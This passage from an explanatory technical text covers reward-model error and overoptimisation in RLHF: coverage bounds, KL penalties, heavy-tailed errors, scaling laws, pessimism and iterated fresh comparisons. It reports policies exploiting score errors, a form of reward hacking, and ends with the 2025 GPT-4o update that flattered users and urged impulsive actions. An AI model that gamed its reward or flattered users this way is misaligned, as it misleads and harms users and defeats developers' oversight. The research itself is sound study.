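With a typical error $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and $C^*=1{,}000$, the loss is at least 0.079, about eight times $\varepsilon$. The square root appears because a reward model can concentrate all its error on one rare answer. If the reference policy gives that answer with probability $1/C^*$, an error of $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*}$ on it adds only $\varepsilon^2$ to the average squared error. In the 1,000-answer example, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.1, so the size of the one mistake is $\sqrt{0.1\times 1{,}000}=10$.

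The theorem gives a bad case for every algorithm, but it does not imply that every reward model with a small average error is dangerous. A matching guarantee has to assume good coverage. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves one for two-stage training with a KL penalty, assuming that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with a bounded true reward and that the learned scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then at most $2R'/\beta$. Let $C_{\max}$ be the largest factor by which any policy within that distance raises the probability of any answer. If $C_{\max}$ is finite and the reward model's mean squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$, the trained policy's average true reward minus the penalty is within a constant times $C_{\max}\,\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

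In the 1,000-answer example with $\beta=2$, the limit on the KL divergence is 10. Always giving the bad answer has a divergence of $\ln 1{,}000\approx 6.9$, so the limit excludes no policy. $C_{\max}$ is 1,000, and the bound is a constant times 316, although true rewards differ by at most 1. Ignoring the constant, the typical error would have to be 0.0001 for the bound to fall to 0.1.

DPO needs more than this. Song and colleagues show that, for any reference policy that leaves some answer uncovered, a policy can meet the same standard of average accuracy for its implicit reward and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy. This happens because DPO's loss is computed only on answers in the dataset, so nothing stops probability from moving to answers that the reference policy never gives. If every policy's answers are covered, DPO has a guarantee of the same form as two-stage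 training. A language model gives every string some probability, so a finite bound exists, but it can be extremely large.

### Whether a KL penalty is enough

The KL divergence is an average, so a policy can make a rare answer vastly more likely and still stay close to the reference policy in KL divergence, as long as it gives that answer only occasionally. Suppose the reference policy gives some answer with probability $e^{-100}$. A policy that gives it 1% of the time can have a KL divergence of only 0.94 from the reference. Whether this matters depends on how wrong the scores of such rare answers can be.

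A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\delta>0$, some policy has an average score above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference policy below $\delta$. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the score and the true reward is light-tailed, such policies can have arbitrarily high scores without being any better than the reference policy.

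Suppose an answer's error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. A policy that gives answers with errors above 1,000 1% of the time raises the average score by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.08. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the average still rises by at least about 10, with a divergence of 0.00015. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

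Kwa and colleagues also prove that the trained policy's average true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit, and the scores have a continuous distribution. To see which case is more realistic, they examined two open-source reward models. The scores of answers from a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. An automated search for high-scoring text found only modest gains, in strings so unlikely that using them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13.

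Light-tailed error is not enough unless it is also independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think this independence does not hold in practice. It does not hold in the feeding task, where the error grew as the spoon moved further behind the head. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

Part of the explanation may be that training usually stops long before it reaches the exact solution. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient training, which changes the policy in small steps that raise its average score. The analysis covers a single prompt, a simple policy and exact gradients. For any length of training and any tolerance, the paper gives a threshold for how often the starting policy gives wrongly scored answers. Below this threshold, the policies trained on the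 score and on the true reward stay within that tolerance of each other throughout training. If each of the 1,000 answers has its own parameter, the bad answer's parameter grows at a rate proportional to the answer's current probability, so an answer that starts a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times longer to dominate. The protection is temporary, because the threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

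Shang and colleagues also show that some errors in the learned reward can help training. If a mediocre answer is common and the best one is rare, training on the true reward can get stuck on the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring the mediocre answer too low avoids this. Shang and colleagues developed versions of ranking accuracy that account for how harmful each error is. These usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

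### Measuring overoptimisation

When more training on a score makes the true reward worse, researchers call it overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how it develops. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the annotators, so its score was the true reward by definition. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised against them. With $d$ the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ constants fitted separately for each method, the gain in true reward followed

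$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d\,(a-b\ln d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

Best-of-$n$ keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. Both curves rise, peak and fall. According to the formulas, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak's $d$ for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times the peak's $d$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

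Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had no higher true reward than policies trained without one, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

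They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers are better among those compared, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores would only have slowed the rise in true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward.

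Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a random share $p$ of all answers relevant. Take any set of at most $M$ comparisons chosen without knowing the rewards, and any policy with an average KL divergence of at most $K$ from a reference policy that ignores reward. The policy's average true reward then exceeds the reference policy's by at most

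$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The comparisons contain no information about answers that never appear in them. The policy can therefore at most pick the best of roughly $2pM$ relevant answers, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. If $p=0.01$ and $K$ is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit only from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and reference policies for which training gets within a constant factor of this kind of limit.

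Real reward models generalise to answers nobody compared, so the theorem need not apply to them. Aouad and colleagues therefore repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a true reward from a 70-billion-parameter model and learned rewards from models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-$n$ reached for each $M$. For the smallest model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\ln M$, 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for $M$. The $\ln M$ curve fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy, but $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better than $\ln M$ for the two larger models trained on noiseless labels.

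The exact formula is therefore less certain than the slow growth. The peaks are also optimistic estimates, because finding them required the true reward, and a developer without it has to guess when to stop. The theory suggests stopping at a KL divergence of about $\ln(pM)$, but $p$ is unknown for a real chatbot.

### Coverage, pessimism and fresh comparisons

Keeping the policy close to answers that people have compared can make the score more trustworthy. Song and colleagues add a KL penalty to DPO, calculated on new answers that the policy generates during training, which need no labels. On a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, this reduced the KL divergence from 45 to 27 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42% to 46%. The method still requires an accurate score near the reference policy and good coverage throughout that region.

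Pessimism means trusting a high score less when there is less evidence for it. Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on $C(\pi)$, which rises much faster than the KL penalty when a policy concentrates on a rare answer. If the penalty in the 1,000-answer example is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(C(\pi)-1)$ with $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the bad answer 1% of the time, compared with 89% under the KL penalty. The drawback is that this policy would still give the rare answer only 1% of the time if it really were worth 10.

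Huang and colleagues apply the idea when choosing among sampled answers, without retraining the policy. They prove that their method's guarantee matches their lower bound up to constants, and that drawing more samples does not eventually make the method worse. In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while that of their method levelled off. The guarantee assumes a small average error on the reference policy's answers and a suitable penalty strength, and it is strong only relative to policies that the reference policy covers well.

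A developer can calculate how likely a language model's reference policy was to give an answer, but Tien and colleagues had to use a second neural network to estimate how far their robots' behaviour had moved from the training data. Penalising the estimated distance did not help, because the policy exploited mistakes in the second network too.

Collecting new comparisons deals with the errors more directly. Suppose a developer trains on the faulty score with $\beta=1$ and then asks annotators to compare pairs of the new policy's answers. About 20% of these pairs contain the bad answer and a good one, up from 0.2% before training, so a few hundred comparisons would expose the mistake.

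Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of annotators. In each round they collected preferences between the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and trained the policy again. After one round, the true reward became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive beyond that point. The best results came from keeping the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original state each time. A policy that had already overoptimised often failed to recover when they continued training it. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

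These models were small, with at most 410 million parameters in the policy and 160 million in the learned reward models. Tien and colleagues had less success with fresh comparisons. For 50 rounds, they added trajectories from the latest policy in the reaching task and retrained both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs stayed high, but the policy stayed poor. New data can correct a reward model only if the model can represent and learn the right explanation. This can be hard. In the scratching task, the network had all the information it needed to recognise a scratch, but the policy improved drastically only when Tien and colleagues added a feature indicating whether the robot had scratched.

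### When users approve of the wrong answers

Collecting fresh comparisons also works only if people's choices reflect what the developer wants. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

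OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the causes. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It says user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. An earlier OpenAI statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

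Users may really have liked the agreeable answers, so this account does not show that the policy exploited a mistake in a model of user approval. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. More votes of the same kind would therefore probably have confirmed the reward signal instead of correcting it. Gao and colleagues had noted that their experiments, which measured the gap between a reward model and its labels, leave out failures caused by a gap between the labels and what people actually intend. The other experiments with simulated annotators leave out these failures too.

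OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the tests with users look good.
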